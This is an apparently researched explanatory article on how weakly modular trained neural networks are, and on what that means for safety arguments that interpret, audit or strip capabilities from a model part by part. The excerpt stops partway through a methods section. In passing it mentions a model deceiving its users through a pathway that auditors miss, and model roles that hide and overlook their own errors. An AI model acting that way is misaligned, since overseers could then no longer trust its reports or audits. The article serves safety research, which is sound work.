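# What weak modularity in trained neural networks implies for safety arguments that divide a model into parts

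## What safety arguments need from a model's parts

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact mostly within themselves and do separate jobs. Engineers train many large neural networks, the mathematical functions behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as monolithic models, which means they impose no division into parts. Several proposals for making such models safe still depend on people being able to understand or check a model piece by piece, cut out a dangerous piece, or treat one model as a collection of separate services. Each proposal rests on a decomposition-based safety argument, which infers something about a whole system's safety from facts about its parts.

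Studies of trained networks find some modularity, though the amount depends heavily on what researchers measure and how. Whether a given amount is enough depends on the safety argument it has to support. A network can have parts that do not do separate jobs, and even if they do, facts about the parts may not settle anything about the whole network.

### Networks and their parts

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes on the result, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights (billions of them in a large model) until the outputs fit the training data. Engineers therefore choose how the network learns, but they don't directly choose the internal procedure it ends up with.

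Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes two kinds of component in a transformer layer. Attention heads mainly move information between token positions, while a multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position. Both kinds read from a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it. All later components can therefore read what any component writes, and nothing in the design isolates one group of components from another.

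These named components are parts of the network's architecture, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a 2025 paper on the foundations of this research, notes that neurons, weights and attention heads often fail to match distinct functional roles. "Module" here therefore means any part of a network that someone proposes as a unit of analysis. It may be a group of neurons, a set of weights, or a subspace, which is a set of directions in a layer's activity. Each direction may be spread over many neurons.

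Researchers test a proposed module mainly by ablation, which means switching it off or replacing its activity and seeing what changes. Barez and colleagues distinguish two properties that such interventions can test. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. To test sufficiency, researchers run the network on an input that lacks some piece of information, paste in the component's activation from a run on an input that had it, and check whether the behaviour appears. This test is weaker than the definition because the rest of the network keeps running. A module that passes might still fail to produce the behaviour with everything else removed, and some of the safety arguments below depend on its working in that case.

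### Simon: weak interaction between parts

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is a classic statement of the idea that people can study a complex system in pieces. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are much weaker than those within them, but not negligible. In the short run, each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on their behavior only in aggregate.

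Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles inside a room insulate badly. If the cubicles start at widely different temperatures, several hours later those within a room will be at the same temperature while the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building will be at one temperature. Once the temperature is even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building. In a square table of the heat-flow coefficients for every pair of cubicles, ordered by room, all the large entries fall in blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number, epsilon.

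A small version of the building shows how much depends on that number. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Heat flows between any two cubicles in proportion to their difference in temperature, with coefficient 1 if they share a room and e if they don't. The temperature x₁ of the first cubicle then changes at the rate (x₂ − x₁) + e(x₃ − x₁) + e(x₄ − x₁), and the other three follow the same pattern. Subtracting the equation for x₂ from the one for x₁ cancels x₃ and x₄ and shows that the difference between neighbours decays at rate 2 + 2e. This is the fast mode, and each room has one. Averaging the temperatures in each room and subtracting shows that the gap between the rooms decays at rate 4e, which is the slow mode.

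Suppose room A starts at 30 and 10 degrees and room B at 10 and 6. An analyst who studies room A alone, as if its wall let no heat through, predicts that it will settle at 20 degrees and stay there.

| e | Share of each cubicle's coupling that leaves its room | Slow rate (4e) | Fast rate (2 + 2e) | Average of room A after 2 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.04 | 2.02 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 16.7 |
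| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 3 | 14.1 |

At e = 0.01, differences inside a room die out about fifty times as fast as differences between rooms, so the analyst can study each room alone and be wrong by only half a degree. At e = 0.5, where half of each cubicle's coupling leaves its room, the two rates are 2 and 3. Room B then affects room A before room A has settled, and a prediction made from room A alone is off by almost six degrees. Even at e = 0.01, room A drifts to 14.1 degrees after 100 units of time. Weak coupling therefore supports claims about a part only for a limited time, which depends on e.

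The example illustrates the idea but is not a model of a neural network. Heat spreads in both directions and in proportion to temperature differences, whereas a network's layers pass activity forward, its neurons are nonlinear, and the input changes which connections matter.

Simon also gave a reason to expect near-decomposability in nature, but it applies poorly to trained networks. He imagined two watchmakers who each assemble watches of a thousand parts and have to put down their work whenever the telephone rings. One builds in stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other has none and loses all progress on a watch at each interruption. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption is one in a hundred per part, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. He argued that evolution similarly favours systems that grow out of stable intermediate forms.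 Training a monolithic network adjusts all the weights together, so it does not need subassemblies that survive on their own. Any modularity it produces must have another cause, and only measurement can show how much there is.

In his essay, Simon admitted that he could not fully settle whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because they miss the parts that are not. A researcher who searches a network for modules could likewise find the modular portion and overlook the rest.

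### Parnas: what one part needs to know about another

One way to think about parts is by how strongly they interact. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas (1972) offered another, based on how much a programmer has to know about one part of a program to work on a different part. He divided a small program into parts in two ways. The program reads lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line (by repeatedly moving the first word to the end), and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

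The first division follows the usual practice of giving each processing step (input, shifting, alphabetising and output) its own module, with a master module to run them in order. All the steps work on common tables, so everyone who writes a module has to know the format of those tables. In the second division, each module hides one design decision from the others, a criterion Parnas called information hiding. For example, only the line-storage module contains the details of how the text is stored in memory, and the other modules get characters from it through a few fixed requests. Parnas found that the two versions differed greatly in how much code likely changes would affect. A decision to stop keeping all the text in main memory would force changes in every module of the first version but in only one module of the second. He also judged that a reader could understand the first version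 only as a whole, though he called this judgment subjective.

A module in this sense can interact heavily with the rest of the program. The line-storage module takes part in almost everything the program does, so a measure of traffic between modules would show it as tightly bound to the others. It is still separate because its interface is narrow. A part can therefore be a module by Parnas's criterion but not by Simon's.

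Parnas also observed that his two versions could be identical as running programs. The division existed in the work assignments and the documentation, and he warned that with efficient assembly it might not be visible in the final code. A trained network has only the equivalent of the final code. Nobody assigned responsibilities to its parts or wrote down their interfaces, so anyone who proposes a division has to recover it from the network itself. That is awkward because, in Parnas's case, the running program fits two divisions equally well.

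### Interpreting a model module by module

The first safety hope is that people can study a model one module at a time, a benefit Parnas listed for modular programs. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) describe how analysts would inspect the function of each module in a trained network and combine what they learn to understand the entire system. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, aim to split a model into clusters that researchers can study independently. Much of the wider field has the same plan. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes reverse engineering as decomposing a network into components and then identifying what each one does.

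The argument has three premises: the network divides into modules, a person can state each module's job, and only a few modules do significant work on any one input. It follows that someone who knows the jobs of those few modules knows how the model arrived at its output.

The second premise is that modules are specialised, meaning that each matters much more for one kind of task than for others. A module that contributes a little to everything has no short description, and learning what it does requires learning what the whole network does. The third premise is that few enough modules are active at once for a person to analyse them. Ten active modules have 45 pairs that might interact, and a thousand have 499,500. Even a network made entirely of specialised modules could be too complex to analyse if most of them were active all the time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses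 research aimed at this condition, with methods that explain a network through the weights it uses on each input.

A safety argument also needs the few modules that an analyst finds to be all the ones that matter. The first limit that Barez and colleagues list for this kind of work is that an analysis can identify a real pathway from input to output but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. A partial account may be enough to repair an ordinary fault, but it is not enough to show that a model isn't deceiving its users, because a missing pathway could be the one that produces the deception.

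### Auditing a model module by module

An auditor wants a verdict more than an explanation, and hopes to reach one by checking each module separately and certifying the whole model if every module is acceptable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a version of this among its research directions. It calls the approach compositional verification, meaning methods for building systems out of smaller verified components, and adds that guarantees for only some modules would still reduce how much of a system people have to control actively. Applying this proposal to a monolithic model would mean dividing a finished system into parts that nobody designed, rather than building a system from components.

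The auditor's first premise is weak coupling, meaning that little influence passes between a module and the rest of the model. Otherwise the module's behaviour on the test bench is a poor guide to its behaviour in place, as with room A at e = 0.5. Even small influences can accumulate, as in the drift at e = 0.01. A language model feeds each token it writes back in as input for the next, so an influence too small to notice in one step may build up over thousands of steps.

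The auditor also has to assume that the boundaries between modules, and the weakness of the links across them, hold on new inputs. Researchers establish both on a sample of inputs. In a 2006 paper on mechanistic systems, the philosopher William Wimsatt warned against carrying conclusions over from one set of decomposition conditions to another. Auditors are strongly tempted to do this because the inputs that matter most are the ones nobody tried. Barez and colleagues list guarantees beyond the tested inputs, and proof that a capability is absent, among the cases where evidence from inside the model is most needed. Testing a model's outputs can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. An audit by parts is attractive because it could provide these stronger results, but it needs correspondingly strong premises to do so.

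Last, the auditor needs a rule for combining verdicts. Software verification has one, called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) describes it as giving each component an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about its own behaviour that holds when the assumption is met. Suppose a self-driving car's vision component guarantees the positions of obstacles to within half a metre, and its planning component guarantees no collisions if positions are right to within half a metre. Together, the two verdicts imply that the car will not collide. If the planner assumes 20 centimetres instead, both verdicts remain true but no longer guarantee that the car will avoid collisions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that local guarantees are meaningful only if the rest of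 the system satisfies their assumptions. Inside a monolithic model, the assumptions are unwritten, and the modules exchange lists of numbers with no agreed meaning.

Without such a rule, the auditor can only add up the verdicts on the parts, and few properties of a system add up that way. *Aggregativity* (Wimsatt, 2022; first published in 1997) gives four conditions that must hold for the whole to be just the sum of its parts, and a system may meet them under one decomposition and fail them under another. Harmlessness, unlike weight, does not reliably add up. A module that recalls chemistry and a module that plans procedures might each pass inspection and still be dangerous together.

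### Restricting a model by removing modules

Suppose a developer wants a model without some capability, such as help with making weapons. If one module carries the capability, the developer can delete that module, or withhold it from most users, and keep the rest. This argument has two main premises. The first is exclusivity, which means that no other part of the network carries the capability, so removing the module removes it. The second is sufficiency, which means that the remaining modules can still perform the wanted tasks.

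Ablation bears on both premises, but its results are easy to overinterpret. If a model stops answering questions about toxins once a module is off, the module may have held that knowledge, or it may have held something that all fluent answers draw on. A double dissociation, in which removing part A harms task A but spares task B and removing part B does the reverse, helps to tell these cases apart. The network may still have a second route to the same capability that the test questions did not use. Barez and colleagues caution that finding and confirming a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour. One reason they cite is the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for the one removed.

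The two premises can also conflict. A dangerous capability may be an unusual combination of ordinary ones, such as chemistry, planning and clear writing, so that no module carries it exclusively. Removing it would then mean deleting at least one of those ordinary capabilities, which would impair many harmless uses.

### Treating a model as separate services

The remaining hope concerns how people deploy a model. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a range of services that each perform bounded tasks, rather than a single agent with its own goals. The separation is clear when each service is a different system, but harder to establish when one network works as translator, programmer and code reviewer. The argument in that case is that each role can be judged and limited separately, so a fault in one does not affect the others.

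A safety argument that divides a model's work into roles, such as programmer and reviewer, needs bounded interfaces. Each role should receive only the information and tools its task requires, and pass on only its product. Engineers can enforce much of this information hiding without examining the network's internals. The argument also needs dispositions, which are standing tendencies such as flattering the user or hiding mistakes, not to carry over between roles. The same weights produce the behaviour in every role, so a tendency that training instils through one kind of work may appear in the others, however narrow the interfaces. If the programmer tends to hide its errors and the reviewer tends to overlook them, the review adds little.

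### Why one score cannot settle all four

A single measurement of a network's modularity can't show which safety arguments hold, because the arguments require such different conditions. A few imaginary networks illustrate this.

A model could consist of two copies of one trained network, with a final step that averages their answers. The copies have zero coupling before that step, but dividing the model into them doesn't help restrict what it can do, because each copy has every capability and removing one leaves them all in place. The division doesn't help with interpretation either, since neither copy is specialised.

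A network could also have one module that stores facts and that all the others constantly read from, much like Parnas's line storage. The module is specialised, and removing it removes the facts. It is also strongly coupled to everything else, and little of the network works without it.

In a third network, two modules exchange no information on ordinary inputs but interact strongly when a rare phrase appears. An analyst can safely treat them as separate when explaining ordinary behaviour, but an auditor who does so will certify the model without accounting for the interaction that matters for safety.

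Modularity scores also differ in what they measure. Filan and colleagues measure clusterability, which is how well a network's neurons can be grouped so that strong connections fall inside groups. They use only the weights, so their score describes wiring. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) concludes that a network can have moderately high modularity in its wiring and almost none in its function, so a wiring score cannot show that parts are specialised. A low score can also mislead. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that people often confuse the claim that single neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's computation is not modular. The first can be true and the second false if separate computations occupy different subspaces while sharing the same neurons.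 A score that groups neurons would then miss those modules.

The n-cut, a common measure of clusterability, adds up the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads out of the cluster. Because it is a total, it can hide details that matter to a safety argument. A developer who wants to remove one capability needs only one cleanly separable module, which may exist even when the n-cut is high, indicating poor clustering overall. For an auditor, one strong link between two modules can invalidate the verdicts on both, and the n-cut may be low despite that link.

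## Clustering a network by its connection weights

The most direct way to look for modules in a monolithic model is to run a clustering algorithm on its weights alone and treat each cluster of neurons it finds as a module. Such clusters are evidence of what *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) calls structural separation, as opposed to functional specialisation.

### From weights to clusters

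Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each neuron, input pixel and output is a node. Neurons in adjacent layers share an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the connection weight between them, so a connection of −0.8 counts as much as one of 0.8. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the results of applying one filter everywhere) instead of a single neuron.

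The n-cut scores a division of this graph into k clusters. For a cluster X, let W(X, rest) be the total weight of the edges that lead from X to other clusters. Let vol(X), the volume of X, be the sum of the edge weights at every neuron in X, which counts an edge inside X twice because it has two ends there. Then:

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads out of it. For Simon's building at e = 0.1, where 17% of the coupling leaves each room, the n-cut is 0.33.

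Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for large graphs, so researchers approximate it with spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and each neuron's total edge weight on the diagonal of a matrix D, then compute the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron.
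3. Treat a neuron's k numbers as coordinates, which makes each neuron a point in k-dimensional space.
4. Group nearby points into k clusters with a standard algorithm called k-means.

This works because the normalised Laplacian, applied to a list of values, one per neuron, returns the difference between each neuron's value and the weighted average of its neighbours' values. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue therefore gives strongly connected neurons similar values. If a network consisted of k disconnected pieces, all the neurons in a piece would share the same point, and adding weak links between the pieces would spread the points only a little. The slow mode in Simon's building is an eigenvector of this kind.

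The method is approximate, so a better division than the one it returns may exist. The user also has to choose k, the number of clusters. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) lists the eigenvalues in increasing order and sets k to the number that come before the largest jump. Each nearly separate piece of the network contributes one small eigenvalue, so the jump comes after the last of these.

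### Why the score needs a baseline

The layers of a network can produce a low n-cut on their own, so a low n-cut doesn't show that training has built modules. For example, a network with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and 10 outputs can be split into one cluster containing the pixels and the first hidden layer, and another containing everything else. Only the 65,536 connections between the first two hidden layers cross the boundary. If every connection has the same weight, these make up 14% of the first cluster's volume and 20% of the second's, for an n-cut of 0.34. Filan and colleagues divided trained networks of this shape into two clusters and found average n-cuts between 0.31 and 0.33, so layering alone could explain nearly all of the result.

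Uneven weights can also lower the score by accident. To control for this, researchers randomly rearrange the weights within each layer many times and cluster each shuffled network. A shuffled network has the same layers and the same weights as the original, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffles, the cause must be the way training arranged those weights. Filan and colleagues call the n-cut a measure of absolute clusterability and the comparison with shuffles a measure of relative clusterability.

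Network scientists more often use a score called Q, which compares the connection weight inside groups with what a random graph would have. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) gives two reasons why Q suits neural networks badly. Neurons connect only to adjacent layers, but the random graph doesn't have this restriction. A standard algorithm for maximising Q also returns groups that span too few layers. Shuffling weights within each layer avoids the first problem because it only places connections where the architecture allows them.

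### Four clusters in small pruned networks

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reported early measurements of this kind, which the 2021 paper by Filan and colleagues superseded. The experiments used networks of the shape described above and three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). After ordinary training, the researchers pruned the networks by setting 90% of the weights to zero, because pressure to minimise connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biology. They also trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They trained ten networks under each condition, divided each into four clusters, and compared each network with 320 shuffled versions of itself.

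| Images | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Weight leaving a cluster, trained | Weight leaving a cluster, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.000 | 2.042 | 50.0% | 51.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.840 | 2.039 | 46.0% | 51.0% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.880 | 1.992 | 47.0% | 49.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.726 | 2.013 | 43.2% | 50.3% | 10 of 10 |
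| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.001 | 51.5% | 50.0% | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.840 | 1.997 | 46.0% | 49.9% | 9 of 10 |

The percentages come from dividing each n-cut by four. Before training, randomly initialised networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, or 58% to 61% of the weight. Training and pruning therefore lowered the share, and in most conditions the trained networks had lower n-cuts than their shuffles.

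But about half of a typical cluster's connection weight still led out of it. Even in the best condition, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, the advantage over shuffled weights was seven percentage points. The paper described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Results were worse for CIFAR-10 without dropout, where one of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions and five had higher n-cuts than all of theirs. Low accuracy doesn't explain this, because the CIFAR-10 networks with dropout were no more accurate, at about 42%, yet nine of those ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffled versions.

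### Twelve clusters and larger networks

Filan and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 with twelve clusters and more kinds of network. N-cuts rise with the number of clusters, so these scores must be divided by twelve before they can be compared with the earlier ones. In the small MNIST networks trained with pruning and dropout, the n-cut was 8.35, compared with 9.25 for the shuffled networks. An average of 70% of a cluster's connection weight went to other clusters, compared with 77% in the shuffled networks. Without pruning or dropout, the figures were 84% and 85%.

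Results for convolutional networks were mixed. After pruning, no small convolutional network clustered better than all its shuffled versions. VGG, a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, generally did so only with both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues note that pruning, unlike dropout, is not standard practice, so the clearest clusters did not come from the usual training setup.

They also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Of the networks tested, these were the most like those used in practice, and each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles.

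| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (mean ± standard deviation) | Gap in standard deviations | Weight leaving a cluster, trained | Weight leaving a cluster, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 22 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 8 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 2 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 57 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
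| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 60 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 5 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

ResNet-50's n-cut is about 60 standard deviations from its shuffled baseline, which is overwhelming evidence that training arranged its weights non-randomly. But the arrangement changes the share of weight leaving a cluster by only half a percentage point. Such a small difference amounts to 60 standard deviations because the shuffles all have almost the same n-cut. ResNet-18 is only two standard deviations from its baseline, but its effect is ten times as large.

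The two networks with the lowest n-cuts have nearly as low n-cuts when their weights are shuffled, so the low values are mostly due to the networks' design. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's n-cut to its modular architecture, in which parallel branches process the same input separately.

### Does pruning guarantee clusters?

One objection to these findings is that pruning removes connections, and a network with few connections might inevitably form clusters. Daniel Filan has replied that sparse graphs need not cluster. Expander graphs, for example, have few edges, but every group of nodes has many edges leading out of it. He conceded that these graphs lack the layered shape of a neural network, so they prove only that a graph can be sparse without clustering. His more direct evidence was that pruned networks usually cluster better than their shuffled versions, which are exactly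 as sparse.

Other results from Filan and colleagues also count against the objection. In small MNIST networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, pruning raised the n-cut from 9.06 to 10.06, while shuffled versions of the pruned networks had an average n-cut of 2.72.

A further test shuffled only the non-zero weights, leaving the pattern of connections intact, to separate the effect of which connections survive pruning from the effect of their strengths. These networks often clustered better than fully shuffled ones, which suggests that pruning tends to keep connections that form clusters. In most conditions, the arrangement of strengths also improved clustering. The exception was Fashion-MNIST without dropout. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports in its detailed results that none of the ten pruned networks in that condition clustered better than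 all of its shuffled versions.

### Do the clusters reflect separate tasks?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they placed two shrunken images of digits side by side. In one task, both images showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits were chosen separately, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task favors processing each image separately and combining the results at the end.

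After pruning, the networks that added digits had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, while those that named a repeated digit had 8.92 against 9.04. This fits the hypothesis. With clothing images, however, the adding task produced a higher n-cut than the other task (8.64 against 8.45), and its n-cut was only slightly further below that of its shuffles. In convolutional networks given the two images in separate colour channels, the adding task again produced somewhat lower n-cuts, but after pruning no network on either task had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles.

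A test more relevant to safety arguments mixed two unrelated kinds of input, digits and pictures of vertical lines to be counted. If networks processed each kind in a separate region, a network trained on the mixture should be more clusterable, and so have a lower n-cut, than one trained on either kind alone. But the mixture's n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. The 2020 experiments had found lower n-cuts for mixtures of MNIST and CIFAR-10 than for either alone, so the evidence on this point conflicts.

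Experiments with meaningless data further weaken the link between clusters and tasks. Networks trained on images of random noise with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffles when they could not learn the labels. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, pruned networks without dropout reached an n-cut of 8.75, against 9.15 for their shuffles, much like networks trained on real digits. Clusters therefore appear when a network learns its data, and repeated weight updates alone do not produce them. But random labels have no natural subtasks, so a network can be this clusterable without dividing its work in any way a person would recognise.

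### Training networks to be more clusterable

If ordinary training gives weak clusters, developers could train for stronger ones. One of the two methods Filan and colleagues tried was to penalise the small eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, since lower values mean that the graph is easier to divide. In a very small digit classifier trained with pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty also lowered the n-cut, but on average the networks clustered worse than copies of themselves with shuffled weights, because the penalty had changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement.

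The second method changed only the initial weights. Before training, the researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and multiplied the rest by 0.6. After ordinary training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled networks, so 48% of the weight left an average cluster instead of 77%, with no loss of accuracy. This effect was much larger than any that arose without intervention, which suggests that digit recognition has many modular solutions that ordinary training doesn't find. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

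Golechha and colleagues pushed further and included language models. Their clusterability score applies to a single weight matrix, whose input and output neurons they divide into k matching clusters:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

A score of 1 means no connection crosses between clusters, and 1/k is the score expected by chance when the k clusters are equal in size. Squaring the weights makes large ones count more than they do in the n-cut.

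For a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering into two clusters gave a score of about 0.6, meaning that 60% of the squared weight lay within clusters and 40% crossed between them. The chance level is 0.5. Even this small margin is hard to interpret. An algorithm that searches for clusters will find some in random weights, and the chance level of 1/k for k clusters doesn't account for this as a baseline from shuffled weights would. The score is also higher for lopsided divisions. If one cluster held 90% of the inputs and 90% of the outputs, uniform weights would score 0.82.

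Pythia-70m, a small open language model, also scored 0.60 with two clusters, but with four it scored 0.24, just below the 0.25 average for random divisions into equal clusters. Some division must score at least 0.25, so the algorithm missed a better one. This method found no useful clusters in Pythia, but some may still exist.

Golechha and colleagues then divided the neurons into arbitrary blocks of equal size and rewarded a high C during training. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, Pythia's C with four clusters rose to 0.97. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers perfectly with every component fully divided. Networks can evidently adapt to arbitrary divisions imposed during training.

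Training for clusterability did not make the clusters in language models more specialised. Switching clusters off or running one alone in Gemma, an open model from Google, revealed hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry question, with or without this training, and the clustered model performed worse. In clustered GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, no single cluster could produce the right answer by itself on 80% of the samples. Another GPT-2 chart is poor evidence either way because the revised paper interprets it inconsistently. According to the main text, only one or two clusters can handle most samples, but according to an appendix, three can. In the CIFAR-10 model, clusters did specialise in particular classes such as trucks, but so did arbitrary blocks of neurons in the ordinary model.

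One clear benefit of clustering for interpretation is that an analyst would have less to study. For each class of image in CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection the network could do without and counted the remaining parameters, which they call a circuit. Circuits in the ordinary model had on average 61.25% more parameters than those in the clustered one. The training had discouraged only 1,024 connections out of 271,424 parameters, so the network must have reorganised its computation well beyond those connections. However, the researchers measured circuit size only in small image classifiers.

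### Significant clusters and weak coupling

Clusters can be statistically significant and still strongly coupled. A significance test estimates how often shuffled weights would produce an n-cut as low as the observed one. The result depends on how much the n-cut varies between shuffles, as the two ResNets show, and doesn't measure how much passes between clusters. Even a small difference, if significant, shows that training left structure in the weights beyond their overall distribution, which justifies looking for modules and provides a first guess at their boundaries.

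An auditor who wants to test clusters separately needs the absolute share of weight that crosses between them to be small, whether training or the architecture makes it small. In the 2020 networks, about half the weight crossed between clusters. In Simon's building example, studying one room alone failed quickly when half of each cubicle's coupling was with cubicles outside its room. The comparison is loose, but these measurements give no support for treating the clusters as nearly independent.

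Even if only a low share of the weight crossed between clusters, that would not be enough to treat them as separate. In the two-cluster division by layers described earlier, only 17% of an average cluster's weight crosses the boundary, but the second cluster receives all its information about the image through those connections, so cutting them would make the network give the same output for every image.

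### Why weights do not reveal function

Two networks can compute the same function and have very different n-cuts. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and the constant added to its sum by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. Suppose a ReLU network has an input layer, two hidden layers and an output layer, with a total connection weight of 1 between each layer and the next. Splitting it between the hidden layers gives an n-cut of 0.67. Rescaling every neuron in the first hidden layer this way changes the three totals to 10, 0.1 and 1, and the n-cut of the same split falls to 0.05. The network still gives the same outputs, and its second half depends on the first as much as before.

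Filan and colleagues addressed this problem when training for clusterability by fixing the size of the weights into each hidden neuron, so that rescaling could not lower the network's score. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* likewise scales each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length before clustering. This removes one source of error, but we still can't tell from the weights which neurons are active on real inputs, or whether two strong connections cancel each other out.

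Separate functions can also be only weakly visible in the weights. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, to separate mixed signals while keeping two groups of neurons statistically independent. The Q score of their weights was about 0.09, compared with almost zero after ordinary training. The two groups were more clearly separated in their activity than in their weights, so someone who looked only at the weights would have underestimated the division.

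Filan points out that large language models pose a more basic difficulty, because there is no obvious way to turn an attention layer into a weighted graph and single neurons may be the wrong nodes. He also writes that the functional role of the clusters his group found is still unclear. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* had warned that people might mistake a limited understanding of a network for a thorough one and be falsely assured that it is safe. Finding out what a cluster does requires running the network and interfering with it, as Hod and colleagues later did by removing clusters.

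Weights alone can settle whether one group of neurons influences another only when no path of non-zero connections leads from the first to the second. In that case, the first group cannot influence the second on any input, including untested ones. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* similarly found that, in networks built from two parts, specialisation rose steadily as the researchers removed connections between the parts, but became reliable only when very few remained. The ordinarily trained networks that Filan, Golechha and their colleagues measured are nowhere near that point.

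## What small networks lose when parts are removed

Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, developed ways to test whether groups of neurons or weights have their own functions in networks not designed to be modular. A third, from 2022, compared different ways of finding the groups. All three used small networks, mostly image classifiers and arithmetic networks, so we can infer little about current language models from their numbers. But researchers still use their methods. They compare the effect of removing a part with the effect of removing random parts of the same size, and they search for the smallest set of connections that can do a task alone.

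### Comparing clusters with random groups

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) derives two measurable properties from an idealised modular network. In this ideal, good performance requires every subtask, only one group of neurons performs each subtask, and each group performs only one. A group is important if the network's accuracy falls when the group is removed, and coherent if its neurons are consistently associated with the same features of the input.

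They divided each network by spectral clustering and then split each cluster by layer, because layers at different depths represent different things. They measured the links between neurons in two ways, by the weights and by how closely two neurons' activations rose and fell together across images. With each measure, they clustered both the whole network at once and one layer at a time, which gave four methods in total.

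To measure importance, they set every weight into and out of a group to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. They measured coherence mainly in two ways:

- The class range is the accuracy drop for the worst-affected class of image minus the drop for the least-affected class. A large range suggests that the group serves particular classes.
- The visualisation score is the strength of the group's response to an image that an optimiser has built to excite it. A high score means that one image can excite the whole group, so its neurons probably detect related features.

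Removing any neurons can hurt a network, and the damage depends on how many are removed and where they are. For each group, the researchers therefore repeated the measurement on 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

They summarised the comparisons with two numbers. The Fisher statistic uses ranks. A group that beats all 19 of its random counterparts gets a percentile p of 0.025, the next rank gets 0.075, and so on down to 0.975. For n groups:

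Fisher statistic = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n

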